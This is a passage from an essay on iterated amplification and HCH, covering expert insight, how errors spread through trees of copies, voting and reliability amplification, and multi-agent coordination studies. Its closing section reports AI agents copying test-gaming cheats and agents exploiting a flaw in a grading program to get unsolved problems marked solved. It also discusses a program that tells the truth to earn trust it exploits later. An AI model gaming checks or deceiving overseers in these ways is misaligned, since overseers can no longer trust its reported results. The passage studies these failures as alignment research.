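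Hugh's tree can answer the puzzle without any of this. It can assign a copy to each of the 451 possible street lengths, and the copy with the street of 288 will find house 204. But this search won't produce the continued fraction, which answers every such puzzle at once. To find that, some copy would have to wonder why the lengths with a solution run 1, 8, 49, 288, and know enough number theory to know where to look for the reason.

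A reader of Zhu's post thought the story made Ramanujan sound stranger than he was. An experienced mathematician could plausibly get to Pell's equation within a minute, and the link from there to continued fractions is famous. Bruce Berndt, who proved each of the 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan filled before moving to Cambridge, was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step. Even Ramanujan's well-known remark that 1729 is the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³) was not a flash of insight, because he had written it down before he came to England.

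This makes Ramanujan weaker evidence for a special ability that can't be put into words, and fairly good evidence for the value of thousands of hours spent on one kind of mathematics. A copy that works for only one day lacks those hours unless the base human has already put them in. Mathematics is also a relatively easy case for the tree, because someone who could never have thought of a theorem may still be able to check its proof.

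Checking may not be enough for universality, though. Dai, who raised the previous section's objection about reverse-engineering a Ramanujan-like prover, thought the work required might grow faster than any fixed power of the prover's own budget. This was partly because the tree might first need a good theory of logical uncertainty, which concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Another reader suggested that a tree could reject any program it failed to understand within its allowance. That would be safer, but the tree would lose whatever the program could do.

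Dai later argued more broadly that if the overseer understands everything a model is doing, and training consists of many small adjustments, then the overseer is in effect programming the model by nudging it. This seemed to him unlikely to compete with ordinary software development by AI systems, let alone with machine learning that doesn't require the overseer to understand the model. He asked what was wrong with the comparison.

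Christiano's answer was that a tree may use an intuition simply "because it works". Suppose a program has announced 500 theorems, and mathematicians have proved all of them. The copies can trust its next theorem without knowing how it finds them. That trust is harder to justify when the program also makes statements that nobody can check, because the copies then have to compare the hypothesis that all its statements are true with the hypothesis that they are true only in the cases people can check. Both hypotheses predict all 500 proofs, so the proofs don't change their relative odds. The copies can still reasonably trust the program because the first hypothesis is simpler.

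They can't do so if the program might be telling the truth to earn trust that it will exploit later. In that case its statements don't reveal everything going on inside it, and the tree does need to find out the rest. So the full burden Dai feared seems to apply to programs that may have aims of their own, and much less to a program that is merely good at number theory. Christiano considered this one of the fuzziest parts of his definition.

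### Insight as a search

In a comment on the competition, Dai also asked whether amplification could recreate creative insight at all. He meant working on a problem for hours or years until a new solution suddenly comes to mind. He guessed that the mind spends that time building and testing ways of thinking about the problem, and uses them to guide a search through possible answers. People can't observe these processes in themselves, so Hugh wouldn't know how to split them into questions.

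Christiano replied that if a reinforcement learner, a system that learns by trial and error from a score, can learn to behave creatively, then so can amplification. A copy can start by having other copies try every possible answer. This looks hopelessly slow. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, handles the same difficulty by searching a small part of the tree of possible moves, training a network to quickly imitate the result, and then using the network to search deeper. Christiano and colleagues describe their scheme as closely related to Expert Iteration, the general name for this method.

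Saunders worked through the idea for a search with two options at each step. As an invented example, suppose a car has certain symptoms and each of ten suspect parts is either faulty or sound. A copy of Hugh can check whether a combination of faults would explain the symptoms, but can't identify the faulty part from the noise as a mechanic could. In the first round, the copies check all 2¹⁰ combinations for many cars, and a model learns from the results which choices it can settle without a search. Each later round adds ten more parts.

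| Round | Suspect parts | Combinations in total | Choices the model settles | Combinations left to check | Left to check if the model never settles more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.07 billion | 20 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 4 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 30 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

If the model improves as fast as the problem grows, the copies never check more than 1,024 combinations per car, and by the fourth round the system finds faults that nobody could have found by trying everything. The last column shows what happens if it stops improving. The search is still far cheaper than trying everything, but it grows by a factor of 32 each round. (The table leaves out the cost of consulting the model.)

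Dai didn't see how the copies could use what the model had learned. In car terms, suppose the model has learned that the gearbox seal is nearly always at fault when there is a burning smell. A copy now faces a car with eleven suspect parts and asks for the best combination in which the seal is sound, then for the best one in which it is faulty. The pattern doesn't help with either question, because each one already specifies whether the seal is faulty. Each takes 1,024 checks, so the total is 2,048, the same as without the model. The copy can't put the pattern to better use because the pattern is inside the model, where the copy can't see it.

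Saunders suggested first asking the model how likely a search is to succeed if the seal is sound. A model that has learned the pattern will give a very low probability, and the copy will search the other half first. This improves the average case but not the worst case. Dai replied that this works only for patterns of the right form. The model might instead have learned a method that turns symptoms into a list of guesses to try in order, which is closer to what a mechanic does.

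According to Saunders, the copies don't need to recover every pattern, only enough to search deeper each round. AlphaGo's first move predictor hadn't learned everything its human experts knew, but it still guided the search well. A model might also apply its method for ten parts directly to eleven, although simple systems were bad at this in 2018. Saunders wasn't sure that this solved the problem entirely, and he said there might be a range of ability in which an unaligned system could solve a problem that an aligned one built with the same learning method couldn't.

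Search combined with learning is a good answer to the claim that insight is out of reach because nobody can observe it. Nobody has to describe the mechanic's knack if a search can find the same faults and a model can learn to shorten the search. But this works only if the copies can recognise a correct answer. In Go, the rules identify a win without error, and in the repair problem, somebody can replace the part and listen. Choosing between two transit designs has no such test. The tree is then like Yudkowsky's Go network with no score, and settles on whatever its own copies find convincing. This limit comes more from the base human's judgement than from a lack of inspiration.

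A longer search also requires that judgement to be more reliable. Suppose a copy wrongly accepts one in every million bad answers. A search through a thousand candidates will probably include none of these, while a search through a billion will include about a thousand and perhaps one good answer. Saunders made a related point about safety, that human insight tends to give either a harmless answer or none because the mind searches only a limited number of possibilities and its habits steer it towards sensible ones. A search through every possible string of text has neither of these protections.

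Christiano agreed that the hard part is searching without introducing harmful optimisation, but said that this was "not really about H's abilities". The difficulty does depend at least partly on H's abilities, since a better judge allows a longer search. Saunders understood the plan to be to extract whatever methods people can describe, limit the search, and accept worse answers. Dai worried that the result would lose to AI systems whose developers accept no such limits. When Christiano said he was content for amplification to fail wherever a reinforcement learner fails, Dai pointed out that a reinforcement learner could eventually learn to do anything, including building other kinds of AI. Christiano wanted only a safe counterpart to the learning algorithm itself. He treated whatever a trained agent might later decide to build as a separate problem, one that a trustworthy human would face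 as well.

### A million owners and no lawyer

Expertise often includes facts and rules as well as trained intuition. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave the example of a business owner who knows what they want from a contract but knows little law, working with a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants. Wentworth expects the two to produce a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. He said he had seen the same problem with product designers who can't code and people choosing a mortgage, and that nobody had found a good solution in centuries.

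Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as the expert. Nobody would pay for that in real life, but iterated amplification might provide something like it, and perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the owner (about 10³⁰) could draft a contract at least as good as the expert's. Wentworth saw no reason to expect this. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy in which nobody thinks for long. Shah agreed that a tree of copies is structured differently from one person thinking for a long time, and said the comparison was mainly an aid to intuition. Christiano said he was picturing the two as equivalent if all went well, and that nobody knew whether it would.

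Another participant defended the intuition with the example of choosing where to buy a house. A buyer with many clones could send one to look at each feature of each neighbourhood in each city, and other clones could combine the reports. With 200 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 30 features, that makes 180,000 short visits. The example is persuasive because the buyer already knows which features matter, whereas the owner may not know which legal rules do. Suppose the draft contract says that the supplier must pay £10,000 for each day that a £20,000 delivery is late. An English court may refuse to enforce such a clause if the sum is out of all proportion to the owner's legitimate interest in prompt delivery. An owner who has never heard of this rule won't ask about it, and neither will the owner's copies.

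The copies can, however, look up facts they don't know. If the contract has 20 clauses and a textbook on contract law has 1,000 pages, they can ask 20,000 separate questions, each checking whether anything on one page affects one clause. One of these questions will pair the relevant clause with the page about penalties. Nobody has to know beforehand that the rule exists, though somebody has to think of using the book in this way. Missing facts therefore mostly mean more work for the copies.

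A lack of fluency is harder to make up for. A copy who opens the book at page 612 hasn't read the earlier pages, and may not realise that the book's "penalty" is the contract's "late delivery charge". If a copy can learn enough from one chapter in a day, the tree will still work. But if reading the page properly takes three years of law school, the owner's copies are in the same position as Yudkowsky's arithmetic students.

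Wentworth's evidence from real businesses fits this case only partly. When an owner hires a lawyer, much of what the owner wants gets lost in the explanation, and copies of the owner don't have that problem. The example is stronger evidence on the question Wentworth was discussing, which was how non-experts could get good advice from an AI model that knows more than they do. But hiring a lawyer at least gives the owner someone trained to read page 612, which a tree of owners lacks.

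The simplest remedy is to use the lawyer as the human in the tree. Hubinger thinks trees would fail to compete if the work needed flashes of insight that they couldn't reproduce, but that only the trained people who supply the data have to be able to break up tasks. Yudkowsky's example is then much weaker, since a developer who wants help with neural networks would hire someone who knows calculus.

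Hiring experts doesn't solve the problem in general, though. If only lawyers can split up legal questions and only mechanics can split up questions about gearboxes, there is no single minimum competence, and developers need a suitable expert for every field. A field that doesn't exist yet has no experts to hire, so someone in the tree has to found it, starting from what people know now. Wentworth made a similar point about dividing up problems in general. Assembly lines show that some problems divide very well, but a plan for alignment that relies on division can fail if even one subproblem doesn't divide.

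### A barrier, or falling odds

If the base human's ability sets a ceiling, there should be some point at which slightly less ability makes a task impossible for any number of people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out an argument against such points in *How might we solve the alignment problem*. Suppose enough people with an IQ of 100 can do anything one person with an IQ of 101 can do, enough people with 101 can do anything one person with 102 can do, and so on. Then enough people with an IQ of 100 could do anything a mind with an IQ of 1,000 could do. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say which step fails and why one IQ point matters so much there.

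Carlsmith noticed that the same reasoning seems to allow enough mice, given enough time, to invent general relativity, which can't be right. He ruled out two ways of cheating: the mice can't form a Turing machine that runs a superintelligence, and they can't try things at random until they hit on the answer. Yudkowsky ruled out the first for his one-day copies. The first round of the search for faulty parts is an orderly version of the second.

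One reader used a weightlifting analogy to show the flaw in the argument. Enough four-year-olds can lift anything that one five-year-old can, and so on up to the world champion, but fifty four-year-olds can't lift the champion's weight because there is no room for them all to hold it. Another reader traced the flaw to the premise, which compares a team with one person, while the chain needs a comparison between two teams. The premise should be that enough people with an IQ of 100 can do anything that any number of people with an IQ of 101 could eventually do. That change makes the argument valid, but the new premise assumes most of what the argument was supposed to show.

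Even if adding people can make up for each small gap in ability, making up for a large gap may take impossibly many. If each extra point of IQ doubles the number of people required, a team of people with an IQ of 100 needs 2⁶⁰ members, about 10¹⁸, to match one person with an IQ of 160. Matching an IQ of 1,000 would take 2⁹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁷¹. The doubling is an invented figure, but any constant factor above one compounds in the same way. Carlsmith notes the practical problem that humans might be able to evaluate something in principle but not have enough people or time to do it.

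Adding more copies may not supply some insights, because a person may notice a connection between two parts of a problem only when both are in their head. A tree of copies can work around this when the parts are small. For example, it can assign a copy to each of the 499,500 pairs among a thousand facts. This doesn't work when each part takes a copy's whole day to understand, because no copy ever understands both.

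Evidence from science suggests that, at least among people who can learn the subject, lower ability makes a discovery less likely rather than impossible. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, has said that scientific output rises steeply with ability, but that there is no line between Einstein and a group ten times as numerous who simply can't do the work. Others would have found general relativity later, when the data had become overwhelming. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having the decisive idea in a day, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing it, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. At one in a million, the tree needs five million attempts to reach 99%, and a much better judge to pick out the good idea. Copies of Hugh who start from the same notes in the same frame of mind will tend to have the same ideas, so their attempts are not fully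 independent.

Shulman also said that below some level people forget the skills of a field faster than they can learn them. A reader of Carlsmith's post likewise took memory to be the real barrier, because extra time doesn't help someone who can't hold what the subject requires. Pointers and notes can make up for forgotten facts, but they can't make a copy fluent, so here the base human's limits do carry over to the tree. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to Carlsmith that the threshold might instead lie where a mind's errors pile up faster than it can find and remove them. A mind just above that point could still do the work, but it would need so much checking that it would be extremely inefficient.

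## How errors spread through the tree

Cotton-Barratt suggests that the limit is the point where a mind makes errors faster than it can remove them. A tree has far more places to make errors than one mind. Suppose a tree answers a question in 1,000 steps, each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, and one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The tree would then get the right answer about once in 23,000 attempts, so any tree large enough to be useful has to correct errors as it goes.

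Whether the tree can correct errors depends on why the copies of Hugh make them. If Hugh misreads a price through inattention, another copy reading the same line will probably read it correctly. If he forgets to consider resale value, every other copy would forget it too. If he believes a false claim because it is well put, the tree can end up selecting well-put falsehoods over truths that are put less well.

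### Slips, and the votes it takes to remove them

The usual remedy for a slip is to do the step more than once. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each copy independently gives the right one with probability p. The tree keeps asking fresh copies until one answer is k votes ahead. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Flipping every vote in a run that ends with the right answer k votes ahead gives a run of the same length that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original run has k more right votes than the flipped one, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such run, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins. A copy with p = 0.9 is right at odds of 9 to 1, and waiting for a lead of two votes raises the odds to 81 to 1.

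Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* and calculate that it takes about k/(2p − 1) votes per step on average when the result is nearly certain. A 98% chance of getting all 1,000 steps right requires a failure rate of at most about 2 in 100,000 per step.

| Chance that one copy is right (p) | Lead needed (k) | Average votes per step | Votes for 1,000 steps |
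|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 | 3 | 3,100 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 6 | 6,300 |
| 0.6 | 27 | 135 | 135,000 |
| 0.51 | 271 | 13,550 | 13.6 million |
| 0.5 or below | No lead is enough | | |

If the base overseer votes for the right answer with probability p above one half, raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts the cost by a factor of about 20, but a tree of the weaker copies would still reach the right answer eventually. If p is below one half, a better overseer can make tasks possible that extra votes cannot, because extra votes make the right answer less likely to win. At p = 0.4, it wins 23% of the time when voting stops at a lead of three, and less than 2% of the time when voting stops at a lead of ten.

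So voting requires the same kind of minimum competence as universality, but the minimum applies to each question separately. Hugh needs to be right more than half the time only in the worst case, when all the wrong votes agree. If his errors are spread over different answers, he can be wrong most of the time and the vote can still come out right. For example, if 40% of copies give the right answer and the rest split evenly among six wrong ones, the right answer still gets the most votes. Meyerson and colleagues state the looser condition that a copy should be likely to give the right answer and that no wrong answer should be more likely.

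Splitting a step can also make it accurate enough for voting to work. If a step has five parts and a copy gets each part right 85% of the time, it gets the whole step right only 44% of the time, which may be too low for voting. If the tree votes on each part instead, a lead of eight votes is enough, and the original step takes about 57 votes in total. But someone has to know how to divide the step, and voting on the five parts won't reveal that a sixth is missing.

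### Reliability amplification

Few questions worth asking have answers that two copies would word identically, and a copy can fail in worse ways than by misreading a number. Christiano set out this harder problem in 2016 and called it reliability amplification. He supposed that a copy is trustworthy with probability 1 − ε and, with some small probability ε, works against the user. The task is to combine copies into a group that is about as capable as one copy and goes bad much less often. (Inputs that reliably corrupt a copy are a matter for security amplification.)

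Without such a step, dividing up the work makes a tree less reliable. If ten copies contribute to an answer and each has a 1% chance of having gone bad, nearly 10% of answers involve a bad copy.

In Christiano's scheme, three copies discuss the question and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves as many of the proposals as it likes, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals. If ε is 1%, two or more copies are bad only 0.03% of the time, and Christiano ignores those cases. Exactly one is bad 2.9% of the time. If the group simply chose at random, a bad proposal would win a third of those cases, and the group would fail 1% of the time, just as one copy does. Any improvement has to come from good copies recognising a bad proposal more often than chance. If they stop nine in ten bad proposals, the failure rate drops to about 0.3%.

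This is a demand on Hugh's judgement, and Christiano described several ways in which it is harder to meet than the demands of a simple majority vote:

- There may be many good answers. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If copies can't recognise good answers other than their own, no amount of voting will bring the failure rate below 1%.
- Some work needs a plan. Once the group takes the first step of one copy's plan for rebuilding the gearbox, it depends on that copy to continue. The copies therefore have to agree on a shared plan that any of them could carry on with.
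- The copies need similar abilities. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others can't necessarily get its own proposal through, but it can steer the group towards whichever good copy's proposal contains a mistake too subtle for them to notice. Using three copies also triples the chance that such a copy is present.
- The time spent arguing about proposals comes out of the time for thinking of them.

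Increasing either ability or reliability therefore reduces the other. Suppose each round of ordinary amplification adds 3 units of ability and makes failures 10 times as common, while each round of reliability amplification removes 4 units and makes failures 100 times rarer. Two ordinary rounds and one reliability round would then leave the system 2 units better with the same failure rate. If reliability amplification made failures only 10 times rarer, one round of each would leave the failure rate unchanged and the system 1 unit worse, so the system could not gain ability without failing more often. The numbers are invented, but Christiano's condition has this form. He thought it quite plausible, but not at all certain, that some procedure meets it.

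How mistakes spread depends on the training method. If Hugh, the base overseer, gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, a model that imitates him perfectly will too, and the next round will build on that model. A reinforcement learner is less affected. If Hugh wrongly gives full marks to a harmful answer 1% of the time, that answer's average score rises by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and good answers still score higher. Christiano made this point, but added that a real learner never optimises its score perfectly, so a small chance of bad behaviour remains for the next round to increase.

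The toy experiments of 2018 can't settle this, because the program that stood in for the human applied its rules without mistakes. Richard Möhn, with funding and advice from Christiano, planned to add mistakes to the program, measure how often the whole system then failed, and repeat the test with reinforcement learning in place of learning from examples. He wanted to find out whether amplification needs a separate step for reliability at all. He left alignment research in 2020 without finishing the study, but by then he had written an analysis of how overseer failures might play out and a report on training a tiny model on easy tasks.

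### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues did finish a very large test of plain voting. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In 2025, the best language models working alone failed this puzzle beyond five or six disks.

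Their system, MAKER, asks a language model for one move per call. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. Fresh calls vote on each move until one reply is three votes ahead. The system discards any reply that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (roughly 500 words), because such a long reply usually means the model's reasoning has gone wrong. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

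Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1-mini because of its price. Some stronger models made fewer mistakes per move, but a million calls to an expensive model would have cost more than several million calls to GPT-4.1-mini, even if the expensive model had never been wrong. So when the base is right well over half the time on a task, voting can substitute for a better base, sometimes at lower cost.

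Splitting the task into small pieces matters as much as voting. If one call had to make 100 moves in a row at 99% accuracy per move, only about 37% of replies would be entirely right. The expected cost of reaching a reliable answer grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, but with one move per call it grows only slightly faster than the total number of moves.

Every prompt included the strategy, which is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model was in the position of Saunders's Bob following the team's manual. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *execution*, which they tested, from *insight*, which they left for later.

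A version of the method for multiplication takes a first step towards insight. Several calls propose ways to split a problem into two smaller ones, other calls vote on the proposals, and the process repeats on each smaller problem. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers in the test and 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers. Copies can therefore vote on how to split a question as well as on its answer. But schoolchildren learn how to split a multiplication, so at least one proposal is likely to be good. When asked to choose between two transit designs, the copies might propose seven splits that all leave out the same consideration.

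### Mistakes that every copy makes

The voting formula assumes that the copies err independently. A shared error is one that every copy makes on the same input, and no lead is large enough to remove it. If there is a 0.1% chance at each step that all copies go wrong together, a tree of 1,000 steps succeeds with probability

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

whether it takes three votes a step or three million. At 0.01% the ceiling rises to 90%, and to reach 98% the tree can afford shared errors in only about 2 steps per 100,000. (These figures assume, as before, that one wrong step is fatal. Many real tasks forgive a few mistakes.)

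The missing resale value and the overlooked warranty in the car examples were both shared errors, so reducing independent errors would not have helped in either case. The rate of shared errors depends on Hugh's own knowledge and habits, so a more competent base overseer lowers it in a way that a larger tree can't.

One reader of Christiano's proposal noticed that reliability amplification has the same gap, because choosing by approval makes failure more likely on questions where most copies fail. Christiano's definitions rule this out by counting a copy as good only if it behaves well on every input. He left the bad inputs to security amplification.

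Shared errors turned up even in the Towers of Hanoi, where every step is nearly the same. Meyerson and colleagues first ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and no move went wrong both times. In the full run, independent errors would have made the first two votes on a move both wrong only once or twice in a million moves. This happened much more often when they allowed long replies and repaired bad formatting. Discarding long or badly formatted replies made it less common.

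Move 10,241 was the worst and took 18 votes. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and on this move the list for the third peg was "14, 11, 10" and so on down to 2. Several replies mistook the first number for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto disk 14, which was actually at the bottom. Some of these replies then wrote disk 13 at the start of the list and others at the end. Votes had to match exactly to count together, so the votes for this misreading were split between two answers. The correct answer won, and extra votes taken afterwards confirmed that its lead would have kept growing. Even so, one unusual list made a model with an error rate of around one in a thousand err repeatedly.

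Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question each time it is asked, or using different models. Rewording would probably have helped with move 10,241, because the model had the knowledge it needed and had just read the other pegs correctly. It wouldn't help Hugh much with resale value, because he understands the question and will give the same answer however it is phrased. Only a person with other habits would catch his mistake, which is an argument for putting a small group of different people at the base, as some defenders of HCH propose.

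A more capable base human may also make the copies too ready to agree. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper on groups of AI agents, reports that larger models reach near-total consensus and hardly ever correct an error once the group has settled on it, while small models stay fairly independent. The paper's explanation is that more capable models give more coherent and persuasive reasons, so the others defer to them. If that is right, a more capable Hugh makes fewer mistakes, but when one copy does make a mistake, the others are more likely to accept it. This happens only if copies read one another's reasoning before they answer, so a tree can avoid it by collecting their votes separately.

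### What a coordinator catches

Copies that work separately can't adopt or correct each other's mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared several ways of organising language-model agents on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They ran 260 combinations of model, organisation and task. Each organisation had the same total budget, so each agent in a team could do less reasoning.

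| Organisation | How it works | Tasks solved | Error amplification in the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and the system joins up their outputs without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Peer debate | Agents discuss and reach a consensus | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Coordinator | One agent hands out the parts and checks the results | 46.3% | 4.4 |
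| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus discussion among the agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the 17.2 from records of the agents' work, as a measure of the extra effort that failures between agents cause. It can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed more than half the tasks. For finished tasks, they put error amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3. When they tried to predict performance from all their measurements together, the error figure had no significant effect of its own. The order of the organisations is more informative than the size of the gaps, and it suggests that some agent should compare the parts before anyone uses them.

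The breakdown by type of error supports this. Agents lost track of a fact established earlier at a baseline rate of 16% to 25%, which is how the warranty in the service-record tree got lost. A coordinator cut the rate to 8.3% and peer debate cut it to 11.2%, while agents working independently stayed within the baseline range, at 24.1%. But checking also introduces failures of its own. The hybrid teams, which had the most elaborate rules for talking to one another, failed to coordinate in 12.4% of cases, against 1.8% with a plain coordinator.

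Results also depended heavily on the task. Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where one agent can read the regulatory filings while another reads the news. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and finished. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although everyone could already see the inventory, and used up its budget on messages.

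Kim and colleagues' best-supported finding is that once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding agents brings little or no benefit and often does harm. HCH has no fixed budget, so this doesn't limit what its tree can do. But any system that someone pays for has a fixed budget, and in such a system a better base can make the tree a waste of money.

On the web-research tasks, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator beat teams with weak workers and a strong coordinator in all three model families. Ought's warning that a mistake by the top copy spoils the answer still holds, but in this test the workers' strength mattered more than the coordinator's. This comparison doesn't apply to HCH, where the same person fills both roles.

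### Falsehoods that win on the way up

The errors discussed so far are accidents that a tree fails to remove. Wentworth argued in 2022 that a tree can also produce errors itself, though he presented the argument as deliberately one-sided.

A copy far down the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by a stirring argument. If the argument is persuasive enough, the copy above passes it on, and so does the next. In a very large tree this will happen in many places, even if no copy means any harm, and copies that receive several such messages will tend to pass on the most persuasive. The messages that reach the top are therefore the most persuasive out of an enormous number, whether or not they are true.

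The number of errors that reach the final answer depends heavily on the copies' judgement. Suppose each node asks ten subquestions and the tree has six levels below the top, so there are a million copies at the bottom. If one in a thousand of them produces a persuasive falsehood, there are 1,000 falsehoods, and each has to get past six copies, including Hugh at the top. If each copy independently spots half of the falsehoods it sees, about 16 reach the final answer on average. If each copy spots 80%, the average is 0.06. To keep the average from growing with every extra level, each copy has to spot at least 90% of the falsehoods it sees, or 99% if each node asks a hundred subquestions.

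But the copies aren't independent. Each one is Hugh, so a claim that has fooled one copy is likely to fool the next, whereas a company's employees are gullible about different things. In the extreme case, the six checks amount to a single check, and if Hugh spots half of all falsehoods, 500 of the 1,000 get through. The actual number is somewhere in between, because a copy higher up sees the claim next to other replies that may contradict it.

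Dai doubted that the tree would have the same problems as real organisations. Nearly all economic theories of why firms and markets are inefficient depend on people having different goals, but copies of Hugh share the same goals. A tree also has as much free labour as it needs, whereas companies have to economise on coordinators. Dai accepted that other problems might remain, but he wanted to know why shared goals and unlimited labour wouldn't overcome them.

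Wentworth answered that much of the difficulty is an information problem. To improve an answer, somebody has to work out which parts of the tree helped and which misled, a problem known as credit assignment. Selfish people make this harder by claiming credit they haven't earned, but it is hard even without them. He had worked at start-ups of around twenty people who were honestly trying to help, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He added that prices would be useful even among people who shared every goal, because each person could learn from them what the others need.

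Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the pandemic, where residents spent hours each week negotiating which activities were too risky. They replaced the rules with a charge: each resident calculated the infection risk of an outing and paid the house a dollar per one-in-a-million chance. Although the residents trusted each other's calculations, the charge still eliminated most of the negotiation. Dai replied that a tree has free labour for exactly this kind of laborious calculation.

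That reply works for the shared house but not for the stirring argument. Extra labour helps with a check that Hugh could do if he had the time, but not with one he would get wrong every time. The selection that Wentworth described can also start without a conflict of interest. Copies of a person keep that person's habits. Wentworth expected them to play down evidence against their own answers, as most people do without noticing, and an answer spreads further without its counterevidence.

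Defenders of HCH propose using nearly all of the tree for checking. Hugh could pass the question on to something like a scientific community, with some teams working on the problem separately and others criticising their work, and copies could ask about ambiguities at every step. Rohin Shah added that the copies can share a sophisticated protocol that only has to be designed once, whereas a company has to train every employee in it. Wentworth agreed and thought the proposals should give this point a much larger part.

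Wentworth did not accept that checking can make up for a lack of judgement. If Hugh can't tell a real expert from an impressive fake in some field, he can't tell which copies are good at spotting fakes either, and asking another layer of copies only moves the problem. Wentworth also objected that defenders answer every problem with HCH by saying the humans can simply do something about it, which implies a long unwritten list of things the humans have to do. One defender agreed that the list exists and said that the system needs a human because nobody could write the list out in advance. This defender was fairly confident that a tree with a hand-picked team at its base would find each item when it needed it. Wentworth thought that someone watching the tree at work couldn't tell it had missed an item unless they already knew what to look for.

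In both positions, the outcome depends on who is at the base. Wentworth didn't expect a society of John Wentworths to fall for persuasive falsehoods, since they would be on the lookout for them, though he wasn't confident of this. He was much more pessimistic about most other people, and noted that most people probably believe a society of themselves would run better than the real one. He also thought his copies would have better prospects if they could run experiments. In the car example, they could replace the gearbox seal and listen. Arguments can't influence the result of such a test, but it is useful only if it measures the right thing.

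### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them running one OpenAI model. Each agent had a programming problem and a file of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit a particular test and told agents that couldn't finish honestly to stop and explain why.

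Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read each other's previous submissions, which the system marked as accepted if they passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This is Wentworth's selection in a small group, because the tests rejected every honest solution and accepted only cheats.

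When Vaid left the cheat unchanged but added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat also cheated. Agents who copied a cheat often gave its acceptance as the reason, but the record also contained working code for a test that no honest solution could pass. A node that rejects a bad reply may likewise still be influenced by it.

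The cheat could also spread without any approval. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated from the start. After one round, 11% of the others cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

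The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of a similar, unplanned event. A hundred agents were working on 71 open mathematical problems. After about an hour, when the group had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the program that marked the solutions. A way to exploit the flaw spread through the group's shared library, and 27 minutes later the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

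Weak HCH has no such library. Each copy sees only its own question and the replies to its subquestions, so a trick can only move up the tree. The danger is greater in a tree with shared records, including one that follows Ought's suggestion of giving copies a pointer to the whole tree so that they can look for mistakes. Handing the work to a new agent also helps. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems when they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. The figure was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

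Warnings worked much better when they came early. If an honest agent pointed out the faulty test before the system had accepted anything, 20% of agents went on to cheat. If the same warning came after the cheat had been accepted, 82% cheated. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

The choice of model mattered more than any of this. With the same record, rules and faulty check, the error spread through nearly every copy of one base but no copy of another. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. The other commercial models, all from OpenAI, copied the cheat at very different rates. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, for example, but from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6-terra. Vaid planted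 the cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the figures may not apply to other kinds of work. A separate study also found an earlier Claude model copying such tricks far more often than an OpenAI one.

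## Experiments with people who each see a small part

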